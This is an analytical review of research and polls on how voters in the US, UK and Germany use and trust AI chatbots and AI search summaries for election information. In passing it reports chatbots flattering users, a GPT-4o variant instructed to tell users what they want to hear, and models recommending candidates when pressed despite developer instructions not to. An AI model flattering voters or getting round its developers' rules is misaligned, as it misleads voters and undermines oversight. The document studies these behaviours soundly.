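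Caucus AI argues that trust in chatbots follows the same pattern as their use, which would suggest that voters who trust chatbots use them and sceptics do not. But its evidence compares demographic groups rather than likely users with everyone else. Among voters under 35, 21% expected to use a chatbot, compared with 15% of all voters, and 31% rated AI at least as accurate as the candidates, compared with 28%. The three-point gap in accuracy ratings could be sampling error. The pattern is clearer among voters of colour, of whom 21% expected to use a chatbot and 37% rated AI at least as accurate as the candidates.

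Even a large gap between groups would not show that the individuals who trust chatbots are the ones who use them. The young voters who ask chatbots about elections might be the more sceptical ones. Group comparisons can also link chatbot use with negative attitudes. In Pew's February survey, adults under 30 were the most likely to use chatbots, at 66%, and also the most pessimistic about AI, with 48% expecting it to harm society and 14% expecting it to do good. These findings do not necessarily conflict, because expecting AI to harm society is different from distrusting a chatbot's answer.

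Pew could have tested this directly by asking its October respondents how far they trusted chatbots' election answers, then comparing the 427 who used chatbots for the election with the rest. The margin of error for those 427 was 5.7 percentage points, small enough to distinguish between the two invented electorates, since 13% of those who ask chatbots are sceptics in one and 80% in the other.

Without that test, the evidence favours a mixed account. A large group of Americans distrusts chatbots and avoids them, which means that much of the national distrust comes from people who would never get a wrong answer directly from a chatbot. Many people who use chatbots for news know that the answers can be wrong, but it is still unknown whether they also distrust chatbots overall.

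### What voters asked, and what worried them

Adam Johnson, a 40-year-old graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours on his porch one September evening going through his ballot with ChatGPT. He told NPR he also used it to plan meals and look for work. He first had it list the races on his ballot, then told it that he usually votes for Republicans but chooses a Democrat or third-party candidate if the Republican belongs to the Make America Great Again movement. When he came to the Senate race, he asked about immigration, on which he leans left.

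ChatGPT summarised Senator Shelley Moore Capito's record on the issue. It found less about her opponent, Rachel Fetty Anderson, and told Johnson that it had avoided assigning her generic Democratic positions without evidence. This was useful because he might not have noticed the gap himself. His request for a list of races was riskier because chatbots did poorly on such lists in the audits.

The weakness Johnson saw in ChatGPT was flattery rather than factual error. "ChatGPT is just kind of a people pleaser," he said. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot may pick out information that reinforces a voter's existing leaning, making the voter more confident without teaching them more. Being alert to flattery may help a voter discount praise for a favourite candidate, but it doesn't help them notice that a race is missing from a list.

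Griffin Ryan, a 21-year-old student interviewed about the 2024 poll, had noticed a similar weakness. He said people could "bully AI tools" into giving the answers they want, and he did not use them for election information. Johnson knew that ChatGPT tended to agree with him but kept using it. Two interviews conducted two years apart are weak evidence, but they illustrate why awareness alone is a poor predictor of use.

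Other voters told NPR that they used chatbots to learn about races with little news coverage, make tables comparing candidates for governor, and check viral claims. Some had built tools to help other people look up their ballots. Pew similarly found that 71% of people who used chatbots for the election used them to check things they had heard elsewhere.

These uses suggest why a sensible person might ask a chatbot they do not fully trust. The choice also depends on the alternatives. A voter who doubts ChatGPT may doubt a viral post more, and for a county race the alternative may be a few yard signs. In the May poll, more than a third of voters thought that neither AI nor the candidates gave accurate information, which fits this explanation. These voters still have to learn about candidates somewhere, and some may use a source they distrust less than the others.

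These uses differ greatly in risk. De la Fuente and colleagues' results suggest that checking a widely reported rumour is among the safer ones. Asking about obscure races is riskier, because the limited coverage that leads voters to ask a chatbot also makes its answers less reliable and harder to check.

Warnings can also come too late. On 2 November, the day before the election, McQue (2026) reported for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. Early voting had been under way for weeks by then, so anyone who had already voted based on a chatbot's information could not act on the report.

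### Reading AI without choosing to

Counts of chatbot users leave out people who read AI summaries but don't use chatbots. In Pew's February survey, 60% of adults said they read AI summaries, 30% said they did not and 10% were not sure. Since 49% used chatbots, at least 11% of adults read AI summaries without using a chatbot. The true share is probably higher, because it would be 11% only if every chatbot user also read the summaries.

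*Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that by August, 77% of adults came across AI summaries at least sometimes, and the share who did so often or extremely often had risen from 45% to 59% in a year. Among those who had seen the summaries, the share with at least some trust in the information also rose slightly, from 53% to 58%, Plainspoke reports.

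Someone who avoids ChatGPT because it makes things up may not think of that when they read the first paragraph of their Google results, because they associate the problem with chatbots and nothing about an ordinary search reminds them of it. Pew's totals cannot show how common this is. The 11% amounts to about 22% of the people who use no chatbot, and 23% of those non-users said that distrust of accuracy was not a reason for staying away. These two groups could be the same people, though that is very unlikely.

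Surveys are also a poor way to count people who read AI summaries without knowing it. People who say they read the summaries evidently know what they are, at least once an interviewer has described them. Those who don't know are among the people who answer "no" or "not sure", along with people who skip the summaries on purpose. In August, 76% of adults under 30 said they often saw AI summaries, compared with 33% of those aged 65 and older. Older people may search less, ask different questions, or see the summaries without recognising them. Eddy similarly notes that the rise since 2025 could mean that summaries have become more common, that people notice them more, or both.

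The potential audience for AI summaries about elections is large. In the May poll, 62% of registered voters expected to use Google Search to learn about candidates, about four times as many as expected to use a chatbot. It is unclear how many of them read an AI summary about a candidate. The number may be much lower, because Google had begun in February to answer many election questions with only links. But voters can't choose whether a summary appears, and a company can restore summaries as quietly as it removed them.

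AI summaries also complicate the usual advice to check a chatbot's answer with a search. Seven in ten adults get news from search engines at least sometimes, often to check whether a story is true (Reed, 2026, *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News*). If the search produces an AI summary, the reader may be checking one LLM's answer against another's. The links below the summary offer a better check, but people who saw an AI summary in March 2025 clicked through to other websites less often than people who did not (Lieb, 2025, *Google users are less likely to click on links*).

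## British voters' use of chatbots and what they learned

In a British trial, people who researched political issues with a chatbot learned about as much as people who used a search engine. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial and a survey of voters after the July 2024 general election. Most of the team worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI. Unlike the American polls, which covered people's opinions of chatbots, the trial tested what people believed before and after using one.

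### Who asked chatbots about politics in 2024

The team surveyed 2,499 adults in the four days after the election. Of the chatbot users, 32% had asked a chatbot about politics or current affairs in the previous four weeks, which the team estimated to be 13% of eligible voters. But when asked where they had found out about politics, only 9% of respondents named chatbots, far fewer than named television (54%), social media (36%) or internet search (29%).

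The gap between 9% and 13% probably comes from the wording of the questions. One question listed sources of political news, such as newspapers and television, and asked which ones people had used. A later question listed topics, such as cooking, legal advice and politics, and asked whether people had consulted a chatbot on any of them. Someone who watched the news every evening and once asked ChatGPT to explain a party's housing policy might name only television for the first question but tick politics for the second. The 9% is therefore closer to the share who thought of chatbots as a source of political news, and the 13% to the share who remembered asking one about politics at least once.

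The paper describes the 13% as seeking information relevant to their vote. That is generous, because the listed topic was any political issue or current affairs, and a follow-up question gave the wars in Gaza and Ukraine as example topics.

Among people who had used chatbots for politics, 87% called the answers accurate, 89% called them useful and 62% thought them politically neutral. The 87% appears to combine "very accurate" with "fairly accurate", so it probably includes people who thought some of the answers were wrong. It also measures only how accurate the answers seemed to users.

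The survey also asked everyone how much they trusted chatbots to provide accurate political information, but the paper does not report the results. The answers could have shown whether people who asked chatbots about politics trusted them more than everyone else did, a comparison missing from the American polls.

### How the trial worked

For the trial, Luettgau and colleagues recruited 1,147 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The trial covered four issues: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19. Participants first used a seven-point scale to rate how far they agreed with 16 statements, half of them true. One true statement was that the UK's ten warmest years on record have all come since 2002. One false statement was that violent crime had risen by more than half since 2010.

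Each participant then researched two of the four issues, chosen at random. The researchers also randomly assigned each participant to use either a search engine or a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model). Afterwards, everyone rated the statements again.

The two issues that a participant did not research served as a comparison. People may change their ratings the second time simply because they have seen the statements before, so the researchers measured how much more the ratings changed on the researched issues. Their main measure was how much research widened the gap between agreement with true statements and agreement with false ones. As with the measures of discrimination described earlier, participants could not score higher just by being warier of all statements.

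Research widened the gap by 0.26 log-odds, with a 95% probability under the statistical model that the effect lay between 0.19 and 0.32. Log-odds are the model's units, not points on the seven-point scale, so these figures are mainly useful for comparing effects. The improvement was 0.02 larger for chatbot users than for search users. Chatbot users were also slightly faster, averaging 17.9 minutes compared with 19.8 for search users.

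### Whether the two methods were equally good

The paper's title claims that chatbots work "as effectively as" search. An estimated difference close to zero is not enough to establish that, because a small or noisy study could easily miss a real difference. Researchers testing whether two methods are equivalent therefore decide in advance which differences would be too small to matter. Luettgau and colleagues chose differences between −0.05 and 0.05.

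Under the usual rule, the methods count as equivalent if the whole 95% interval for the difference lies inside the band, and as different if it lies entirely outside. Any other result is inconclusive. This trial's interval, −0.09 to 0.13, extended past both ends of the band, so the trial did not establish equivalence.

The paper cites the interval, which "fully encloses" the band, as further support for no difference. This reverses the rule, which requires the interval to fall inside the band. A trial with ten participants would almost certainly have produced an interval enclosing the band too, because so little data would be compatible with nearly any result.

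The average improvement of 0.26 gives an idea of how much room the interval leaves. If that average is correct, the gains in the two groups could have been roughly as follows:

| Difference between the groups | Gain with search | Gain with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| −0.09 (lower end of the interval) | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| 0.02 (best estimate) | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 0.13 (upper end of the interval) | 0.20 | 0.33 |

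Chatbot users might have learned about 30% less than search users or about two-thirds more. But they learned something in every row, so the trial is good evidence that these chatbots did not misinform people on average.

Luettgau and colleagues' second argument is that their model fit the data no better when it distinguished between chatbots and search. That is a reason to prefer the simpler model without the distinction, but it does not show that the difference between chatbots and search was small enough to ignore.

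The AI Security Institute's public summary, *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, also describes the gains as almost exactly equal. But the trial does support the summary's more modest claim that there is "little evidence that conversational AI makes people less informed".

Some of the statements were also mislabelled. For example, the paper's list of true statements includes one that renewables already provide 50% of the UK's energy. That is roughly right for electricity but far too high for energy as a whole, which includes petrol and gas for heating. A participant who learned the difference from a chatbot or a website would have been scored as less well informed. Errors like this affect both groups, so they do not obviously favour either method, but they make any real difference between the methods harder to detect.

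### Chatbots told to flatter or persuade

A chatbot that normally informs people well might still mislead them if it flatters them or takes a side. Luettgau and colleagues tested this in a further trial with 1,711 people. Some used ordinary GPT-4o, and others used GPT-4o with extra instructions.

The sycophantic version received the participant's political views on the issue, along with instructions to treat the participant as an expert and tell them what they wanted to hear. The persuasive version had to argue for a randomly chosen side of the issue, so about half the time it argued against what the participant already believed.

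Neither version had a detectable effect on how well people told true statements from false ones. The estimated difference from ordinary GPT-4o was 0.03, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.12, so here too a small effect remains possible. This is mildly reassuring for people like Adam Johnson, the West Virginia voter who considered ChatGPT a people pleaser, because it suggests that a chatbot can flatter its users without leaving them noticeably worse informed.

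In the persuasion test, however, the model was instructed to use only accurate information, so the trial could not show what happens when a chatbot argues from false claims, as the always-wrong model did in Jones and colleagues' experiment.

### Other comparisons with search

In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey reached a similar result in two American experiments, one on crime rates and one on vaccine safety. They randomly assigned people to ChatGPT, Google Search or no help. ChatGPT users learned more than people without help and were confident in what they had learned, but they did not differ substantially from Google users in learning or confidence. However, people who engaged directly with ChatGPT understood the material better than people who used Google.

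*Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps* reports a less favourable result from an experiment with 922 people in the United States and India. Participants who looked for political news with GPT-4o thought they had learned more but were worse at recognising misinformation, especially when they used it as a chatbot. Women and other non-male participants gained more knowledge than men but also lost more accuracy.

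The results may differ because people needed different kinds of information. The chatbots in the British trial had no web search and answered from their training. The trial covered issues that people had written about for years. In the American and Indian experiment, GPT-4o had to find news articles. A related audit of 80,640 political searches in 11 countries found that the articles GPT-4o retrieved were less relevant and more controversial than those from Google News. Chatbots may therefore compare well with search on long-running issues but badly on recent campaign news.

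The experiment also gives reason to be cautious about surveys that ask users how accurate or helpful a chatbot was. Participants felt better informed even though they had become worse at spotting falsehoods, and the same could have been true of some of the 87% who called chatbots accurate in 2024.

### Use by 2026

Two years after the general election, Yousefi, Tappin and Madsen repeated the 2024 question about sources in a survey of 2,137 UK adults for the London School of Economics (LSE). *How AI is shaping elections* reports that 20.3% named chatbots, up from 9% in 2024, and 24.6% named the AI summaries above Google's search results.

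Use has almost certainly grown, but perhaps not as much as these figures suggest. In the LSE sample, 93.1% had used a chatbot. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, found nearly the same share, 92.7%, among 2,002 people on Prolific. They warn that such volunteers are more comfortable online than the general public, and they cite a 2026 Ipsos study for the BBC that put the national figure at 58%. The LSE sample matched the population on age, gender and ethnicity, but matching on these traits does not correct for unusual familiarity with AI.

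The LSE survey also asked what people had used AI for:

| Political use of AI | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Checking facts | 35.8% |
| Learning about a specific issue | 33.5% |
| Learning about a politician | 17.1% |
| Learning about elections or how they work | 12.8% |
| Deciding whom to vote for | 4.5% |

More people had checked political facts with AI than named either chatbots or AI summaries as a source of political information. This resembles the gap between 9% and 13% in 2024. Someone who sees a claim on social media and asks ChatGPT whether it is true may count only social media as a source. Surveys that ask only about sources will therefore undercount the people who rely on chatbots for political facts.

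A poll for the think tank Demos found that 20% of adults had used a chatbot or an AI search service to find information about the local and devolved elections of 7 May 2026 (Local Government Lawyer, *Thinktank urges Government to close regulatory gap on “unreliable” AI services*). *From chatbots to the ballotbox* (Luxton, Frelin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed Scotland in the week before it elected a new parliament that day, and found that 71% of respondents never used chatbots for the election and 7% used one to help decide their vote. Those who used AI for political information did so mainly for convenience, with 44% using it because it was faster than other sources and 36% because it was easier.

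### Whether users trusted chatbots more than other people did

British surveys seem to differ sharply on trust. In the LSE survey, most people rated the political information they got from AI as mostly or completely accurate. In the Demos poll, 49% of adults did not trust chatbots for election information, the same share as for social media, and 47% worried that chatbots would spread inaccurate information about elections. That poll covered 2,005 adults across the UK, according to Opinium's *AI, elections and online misinformation*.

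| Source | Date | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | July 2024 | People who had asked a chatbot about politics | 87% found the answers accurate |
| Enock and Margetts | December 2025 | UK adults on Prolific | 63% trusted chatbots at least somewhat on elections |
| Local Government Lawyer, on Demos | April–May 2026 | UK adults | 49% did not trust chatbots on elections |
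| Luxton and colleagues | Week before 7 May 2026 | People in Scotland | 13% found AI's political information very or completely accurate |

Much of the disagreement arises because the researchers surveyed different people and set different thresholds. Somebody who thinks chatbots are usually right but sometimes wrong could belong to the 87% and the 63% but not to the 13%. Given the error rates in the audits, that view might also be the best calibrated. Many of the people who told Demos that they distrusted chatbots may never have asked one about an election.

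Unlike the polls, Enock and Margetts compared trust among people who used chatbots at least weekly with trust among everyone else. For each of six topics, regular users had 3.3 to 4.5 times the odds of trusting chatbots, after allowing for age, gender, education and political views. No other characteristic mattered nearly as much. For elections, the odds imply that roughly three-quarters of regular users trusted chatbots at least somewhat, compared with about four in ten other people.

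In Britain, the people who distrust chatbots are mostly not the people who use them. The survey cannot show why. Distrust may keep people from using chatbots, or regular use may build trust, especially if users seldom notice errors. The survey also measured chatbot use in general, and someone who uses ChatGPT every day for work may never ask it about politics.

Luxton and colleagues suggest the opposite, that familiarity makes people more sceptical. In their survey, 40% of all respondents considered AI biased, compared with 48% of those aged 16 to 24 and 47% of those aged 25 to 34, the age groups that used chatbots the most. This is weaker evidence because it compares age groups instead of individuals. Bias also differs from error, since a chatbot can give a one-sided selection of accurate facts.

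### Why trust is lowest for voting decisions

People in the LSE survey generally trusted the political information they got from AI, except for help deciding how to vote. Few had used AI for this, although 14.1% were open to doing so in future.

One possible explanation is that people become more careful as the stakes rise, in which case they would also distrust chatbots on other matters where a mistake can have serious consequences. Another is that they consider a vote a personal choice, which a machine should not make for them however good its information is. They would then distrust chatbots mainly on personal matters.

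Enock and Margetts asked about six topics and several sources, so their survey allows a rough test. The table shows the share of respondents who trusted each source at least somewhat.

| Topic | Chatbots | Online search | Experts | Friends and family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public services | 71% | 90% | 88% | 87% |
| Climate change | 70% | 81% | 91% | 66% |
| Legal matters | 69% | 85% | 97% | 76% |
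| Health | 67% | 82% | 97% | 80% |
| Elections | 63% | 79% | 87% | 80% |
| Personal relationships | 38% | 48% | 78% | 90% |

People trusted chatbots almost as much on health and law as on climate change, even though bad advice about an illness or a court case can do serious harm. Trust was much lower only for personal relationships, the one topic on which people trusted friends and family more than experts. This favours the second explanation, but only indirectly, because the survey asked about information on elections rather than advice on how to vote. Trust was four points lower for elections than for health, but only about 670 people rated each topic, so the gap could be due to chance.

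The LSE results support the same conclusion. If high stakes caused the distrust, people should also have been wary of what chatbots told them about how elections work, since a wrong deadline or identification rule can keep someone from voting. But Yousefi and colleagues reported only one exception, voting decisions. Fear of manipulation could be a third explanation, because a biased chatbot can do more damage when it recommends a party than when it explains a policy.

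This pattern of trust is a poor match for the errors in the audits, which were most common on changed rules and local facts. Voters who refuse a chatbot's advice on whom to support but accept its answer about postal voting are not protecting themselves from those errors.

Chatbots can influence votes even when they refuse to give voting advice. Among LSE respondents who had asked AI about a politician, 10.1% said the answer made them view the politician less favourably and 9.6% said more favourably. People's own accounts of what changed their minds are often unreliable, but these show how a request for facts can affect a voter's choice.

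### How far the trust was warranted

The trial is the main evidence that British users were right to trust chatbots in 2024. People who used chatbots came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones on four issues that mattered to voters. This held for three families of models, and there was no sign that a search engine would have served them better, so someone who called a chatbot's account of immigration policy "fairly accurate" that summer was probably right.

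This does not extend to every question that voters asked. Kalai and colleagues' argument implies that models should make fewer errors about widely discussed issues such as immigration than about local facts. The trial included no statements about registration, deadlines, identification or candidates. Results were less encouraging in tests that covered elections. In May 2024 the German outlet Correctiv found that Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT gave inaccurate political information and invented sources, according to the Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks*. In 2026 Demos still found factual errors in a third of answers about the Scottish election.

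The models in the trial are also out of date. Search engines now show AI summaries, so repeating the trial would partly compare chatbots with those summaries.

The average would still rise if most participants learned something and a few came away with a new false belief. Luettgau and colleagues measured what people believed but did not check whether each chatbot answer was correct, so they could not tell how often a chatbot misled someone or whether that person noticed.

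The researchers also did not ask whether participants knew about hallucinations. Only 6% of the people in the trials had never used a chatbot, so the trials provide little evidence about those who avoid them. The researchers did ask participants how much they trusted AI systems to be accurate on each issue, both before and after the participants did their research. The paper combines these answers with ratings of trust in politicians, the media, experts and the internet, and reports no detectable difference between chatbot and search users in how this overall trust changed. The researchers could analyse the AI ratings separately to test whether people who distrusted chatbots from the start learned less from them or were better at rejecting false claims.

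## Two chatbots built to advise voters, in Germany and the United States

In the week before the European Parliament election of June 2024, 331 Germans discussed parties and policies with a chatbot designed to help them decide how to vote. Researchers at Saarland University surveyed all of them and later interviewed ten. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (Zhu, Hartland and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the ten knew that chatbots make errors, yet few questioned what this one told them. Unlike the British trial, the study covers awareness and trust in the same people, but it did not measure the chatbot's accuracy.

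### Voting advice before chatbots

A voting advice application compares a voter's views with the positions of parties or candidates. Germans used the best-known one, the Wahl-O-Mat of the Federal Agency for Civic Education, 14.8 million times before the 2024 election. The user agrees with, disagrees with or stays neutral on each policy statement, and the program calculates how closely the answers match each party's. The formula is public and fixed, so the same answers always produce the same ranking.

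In two experiments during the British general election of 2024, Germann, Cioroianu and colleagues found that people's party preferences moved toward the advice these tools gave them, and that the advice affected how they voted.

The tools' users also tend to be young, educated and already interested in politics, partly because the statements assume some political knowledge. One Saarland interviewee compared reading the Wahl-O-Mat's results to walking into "a wall of text". A chatbot can explain a term or compare two parties in a sentence, so the researchers wanted to try one.

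A chatbot's claim about what a party proposes is either right or wrong, but whether a recommendation is accurate also depends on how much weight each issue gets. *Trustworthiness of voting advice applications in Europe* points out that there is no agreed standard for judging recommendations.

### How the German study worked

The Saarland chatbot ran on GPT-4o with special instructions in German. It gave no sources and had no collection of party documents to consult. The researchers left these out so that added features would not change how people perceived an LLM's truthfulness and bias.

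Each conversation had two stages. In the first, users could ask anything about the election. In the second, they picked the parties and topics that interested them, and the chatbot presented policy statements one at a time. After each reply, it explained how the user's view compared with those of the chosen parties. After ten statements, it ranked the parties. Users typically spent about ten minutes and sent 15 messages, but only 39% responded to all ten statements.

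The participants came from Prolific and were unlike the German electorate:

| | Participants | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Had used the Wahl-O-Mat | 88% | About 37% |
| Favoured the Greens | 23.6% | 11.9% of the vote |
| Favoured the conservative CDU/CSU | 6.9% | 30.0% of the vote |
| Favoured the far-right AfD | 7.3% | 15.9% of the vote |

The participants' median age was 30, and about half used a chatbot at least weekly. They leaned left, and those further to the right were more likely to think the chatbot was biased, so a more typical group of Germans might have trusted it less.

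The researchers warned participants about AI-generated misinformation only after they had used the chatbot, before they left the survey. A second message before election day repeated the warning. The late timing made the conversations more natural, since nobody had just read that the answers might be false. But all ten interviewees had read at least one warning by the time they described the risks of chatbots, so some of their caution may have come from the warnings.

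### Knowing about errors without suspecting any

Some of the caution came from experience. A 28-year-old woman said ChatGPT had often given her false information, including a mathematical explanation that was only half right. A 53-year-old man said of chatbots, "I would never blindly rely on it", especially for elections. The interviewees agreed that voters should use a chatbot only as a starting point when preparing to vote.

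They were much less critical of the chatbot they had just used. Most trusted it to some degree, including those with a negative view of AI, and none could recall a specific false or biased answer. Among all 331 participants, 56.1% rated its accuracy 6 or 7 out of 7, and only 11.5% thought it had portrayed some parties more favourably than others.

The paper lists the interviewees' survey answers, so their general remarks can be set beside the ratings they gave:

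| Interviewee | Effect of AI writing on society | View of chatbots | Accuracy of this chatbot, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 53 | Good | Would never rely on one blindly | 7 |
| Woman, 28 | Bad | Would not trust them completely | 6 |
| Man, 21 | Good | Very risky as a person's only source | No rating |
| Non-binary person, 45 | Bad | Had never used an LLM before | 4 |

Interviewees could give a chatbot 7 out of 7 and say they would never rely on it blindly without contradicting themselves, if they believed it happened to make no errors this time. But they had weak grounds for believing this, because they had mostly not compared its answers with anything.

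The ratings also cannot show that people trusted the chatbot too much. Zhu and colleagues recorded the conversations but report no check of the chatbot's statements, so its accuracy is unknown. Participants also rated only how accurately the chatbot had described "the varying perspectives on the issues". They could give it a 7 without having an opinion on whether it would get a postal-voting deadline right. Of the 555 messages that the researchers classified from the open stage, only 19 concerned voting procedures and 4 concerned regional matters, such as where to vote in a district of Berlin.

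Still, the ten interviewees probably received at least one wrong answer. If each received ten answers containing factual claims about parties, and 5% of such answers were wrong, independently of one another, the group would have received about five wrong answers, and the chance of receiving none would be below 1%. With an error rate of 1%, that chance would be 37%. The interviewees therefore probably missed an error, unless GPT-4o was very accurate about German parties. That is less likely, since Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, cite earlier research in which general-purpose LLMs struggled to place German parties where the parties had placed themselves in the Wahl-O-Mat.

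The sizes of the two groups also limit the finding. The evidence on awareness comes from ten people, whom the researchers chose for their range of opinions, while the 56.1% comes from all 331. In the survey, the researchers asked the other 321 whether AI writing was good or bad for society, but not whether they knew about hallucinations.

### The interviewee who needed a reminder

The 45-year-old in the table had a negative view of AI and no experience with LLMs, but trusted the chatbot because it appeared competent. They accepted its recommendations at face value until somebody reminded them that it could be inaccurate. They recognized only then that they should have been suspicious, because the chatbot had echoed their opinions and never disagreed with them.

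The interviewee already knew that chatbots make errors, and the reminder seems to have made them suspicious of this particular conversation, but too late to affect how they read the answers. The experiments on warnings bear on whether an earlier reminder would have helped. The interviewee noticed flattery, as Adam Johnson did with ChatGPT, rather than a false claim about a party.

The interviewee took the chatbot's recommendations at face value but rated their trust in it only 4 out of 7. They also gave the highest possible answer, 5 out of 5, when asked how likely they were to use such a chatbot again. This fits Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance, because the interviewee relied on the chatbot despite trusting it only moderately. However, this was a single person, who may simply have chosen the middle of the scale because they had no way of judging.

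### What earned trust

The interviewees mentioned the chatbot's professional tone, coherent arguments and detailed answers. One thought it wrote in a "scientific" way. These qualities are poor signs of accuracy, since false answers can have them too.

Some users also trusted the chatbot because its recommendations matched their experience of preparing for earlier votes. This is a better reason, since it checks the chatbot against something outside it. A committed nationalist, for example, would notice an error if an application ranked the Greens first. But it is a weak test of this chatbot because users chose which parties it compared, so someone who picked three parties they liked was bound to see one of them ranked first. A recommendation can also be right even when the explanation misstates a party's policy on an issue such as electric cars.

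When the researchers asked what would make such a chatbot more trustworthy, all but one of the interviewees wanted references. Some wanted to know what text the developers had trained it on, or who stood to gain from the chatbot. The 21-year-old in the table suggested that an outside company should audit it and certify that it was neutral.

An audit can show voters how often a chatbot is wrong, which helps them judge how much to trust it overall. A reference lets them check a particular claim if they open it and the page supports the claim, but Fan and colleagues found that the page often did not.

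### A first step in research

Zhu and colleagues are more hopeful than the civic organisations that fear LLMs will mislead voters. They thought their participants were shrewd, because the participants treated the chatbot as a tool for preliminary research and believed that voters are responsible for checking what they learn. If people do behave this way, trusting a chatbot's answers for ten minutes does little harm, because they will catch false claims when they check.

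The study did not observe what people did next, because the logs ended with the conversation. The 53-year-old's remark that "you have to do your own research" is about what voters should do, and people who have just read a warning from a university may be especially likely to agree with it.

One interviewee's account suggests that people's habits can differ widely from their principles. The 21-year-old who called chatbots very risky as an only source also said that he always consults several sources to verify new information. But when using the Wahl-O-Mat, he said, he "only ever looked at these percentages" and rarely read more than a few sentences of the official explanations, which were on the same website. He may check surprising news carefully and still skim a party ranking, even though the ranking is the part of voting advice that most directly affects a vote.

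The chatbot also gave no links, which made checking harder than usual. A user who wanted to verify a party's position had to leave the conversation and find the manifesto. Experiments that record whether people open a source give better evidence on checking than interviews that ask people whether they intend to check.

Other findings in the study give the hopeful view some support. Several interviewees said the conversation made them think about why they held an opinion, which clicking a button had not done. The odds of reporting a greater gain in political knowledge were about twice as high for people without a degree as for people with a master's degree or higher. Both findings rely on self-reports, though, and the American and Indian experiment with GPT-4o gave reason to treat those with caution.

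### How good a chatbot's voting advice is

Ordinary chatbots now give voting advice too. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a voter named Taylor who wanted to stop Spencer Pratt, the Republican candidate for mayor of Los Angeles. Claude linked to voter guides, described the races and advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass. Before the 2024 presidential election, OpenAI announced that it had instructed ChatGPT not to recommend candidates, but Atkinson and Saproza found that the models they tried usually recommended candidates when pressed.

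Atkinson and Saproza fill part of the gap left by the Saarland study by comparing a chatbot's recommendations with a benchmark. They used a survey of 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 federal election. Respondents placed themselves on scales from 1 to 11 on taxes and social spending, immigration, and climate policy, and rated the importance of each issue from 1 to 5. Atkinson and Saproza gave Gemini 3 Flash only these numbers and asked it which party each person should vote for.

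For the benchmark they used experts' ratings of where the parties stand and calculated the mismatch between each voter and each party:

mismatch = sum over the three issues of importance × |voter's position − party's position|

For example, a voter at 9 on immigration is two points from a party at 7. This gap adds 10 to the mismatch if the voter gives immigration an importance of 5, but only 2 if the importance is 1. The party with the smallest total is the best match.

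Gemini chose the best-matching party for just under 70% of voters. Its choice was a better match than the party they had voted for in just over half of all cases, the same party in just over a third, and a worse match in about 12%.

The errors favored some parties over others. Gemini recommended the AfD to 29% of voters, compared with 19% under the benchmark, and the left-wing party Die Linke to fewer than 2%, compared with 5%. Atkinson and Saproza suggest that the AfD may appear more often in the training data, or that Gemini may place the parties differently from the experts, but they cannot tell which. If the recommendations came from a published formula, a critic could find the cause.

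Errors like these would be hard for the Saarland interviewees to notice. Gemini usually chose a party from the correct side of politics but the wrong party within it. It recommended the AfD mostly to people whose best match was the conservative CDU/CSU or the liberal FDP, and it recommended the more moderate SPD to most people whose best match was Die Linke. A left-wing voter who is told that the SPD suits them best has little reason to doubt it, because the advice fits what they know about themselves. The interviewees' best reason for trusting a chatbot was that its answers agreed with their earlier experience, but many of these wrong answers would agree with it too.

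The voters who would benefit most from a chatbot's advice may also be the least able to notice its mistakes. Following Gemini's advice would have improved the match between people's choices and their views 43% more for those with the least interest in politics than for those with the most. The least interested would have gained more because their own choices matched their views less well, which suggests that they knew less about the parties.

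The benchmark covers only three issues, which leaves out most of what people vote on, such as whether they think a party is competent or honest. It also describes voters' views in numbers, which real users do not do. Gemini processed the voters in files of twenty, so it might do better or worse in a conversation with one person. Its errors and successes can't be assumed to apply to the Saarland study, which used an older model from another company.

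### Restricting a chatbot to vetted sources

Developers can try to prevent errors instead of relying on users to catch them. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation. A program searches documents chosen by the developers, who trust them, for passages relevant to a user's question, and the LLM writes its answer from those passages. The LLM then doesn't have to reconstruct a little-known candidate's record from its training, the kind of task on which Kalai and colleagues expect it to fail.

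Several research teams have built election chatbots this way. Sevi's team at the University of Toronto uses party platforms, speeches and voter guides (Macdonald, 2026). *A conversational AI toolkit for citizen deliberation in party primary elections* takes a simpler approach, letting a general chatbot search the web freely, guided by a prompt. The prompt can include instructions to be neutral and use good sources, but the model still selects what it reads and may select poor sources.

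The largest test of a restricted chatbot took place in California and Texas during the 2024 campaign. Researchers built a voter guide that drew its answers from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan online reference on American elections, and tested it on 2,474 eligible voters. Users rated its information as accurate, trustworthy and unbiased, according to Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*. Compared with people who used whatever source they preferred, users of the guide also reported a stronger intention to vote, less hostility toward the other party's supporters, and a closer fit between their policy views and their chosen candidates.

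*A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) also reports a national survey in which a significant share of American adults were open to using AI for voter information, though worries about accuracy and bias persisted. The worries come from the survey and the favourable ratings from the experiment, so together they don't show that trying a good guide eases people's worries about AI. Worried people may have rated the guide as highly as everyone else, as some of the Saarland interviewees with a negative view of AI did, or they may have given the lower ratings within a favourable average.

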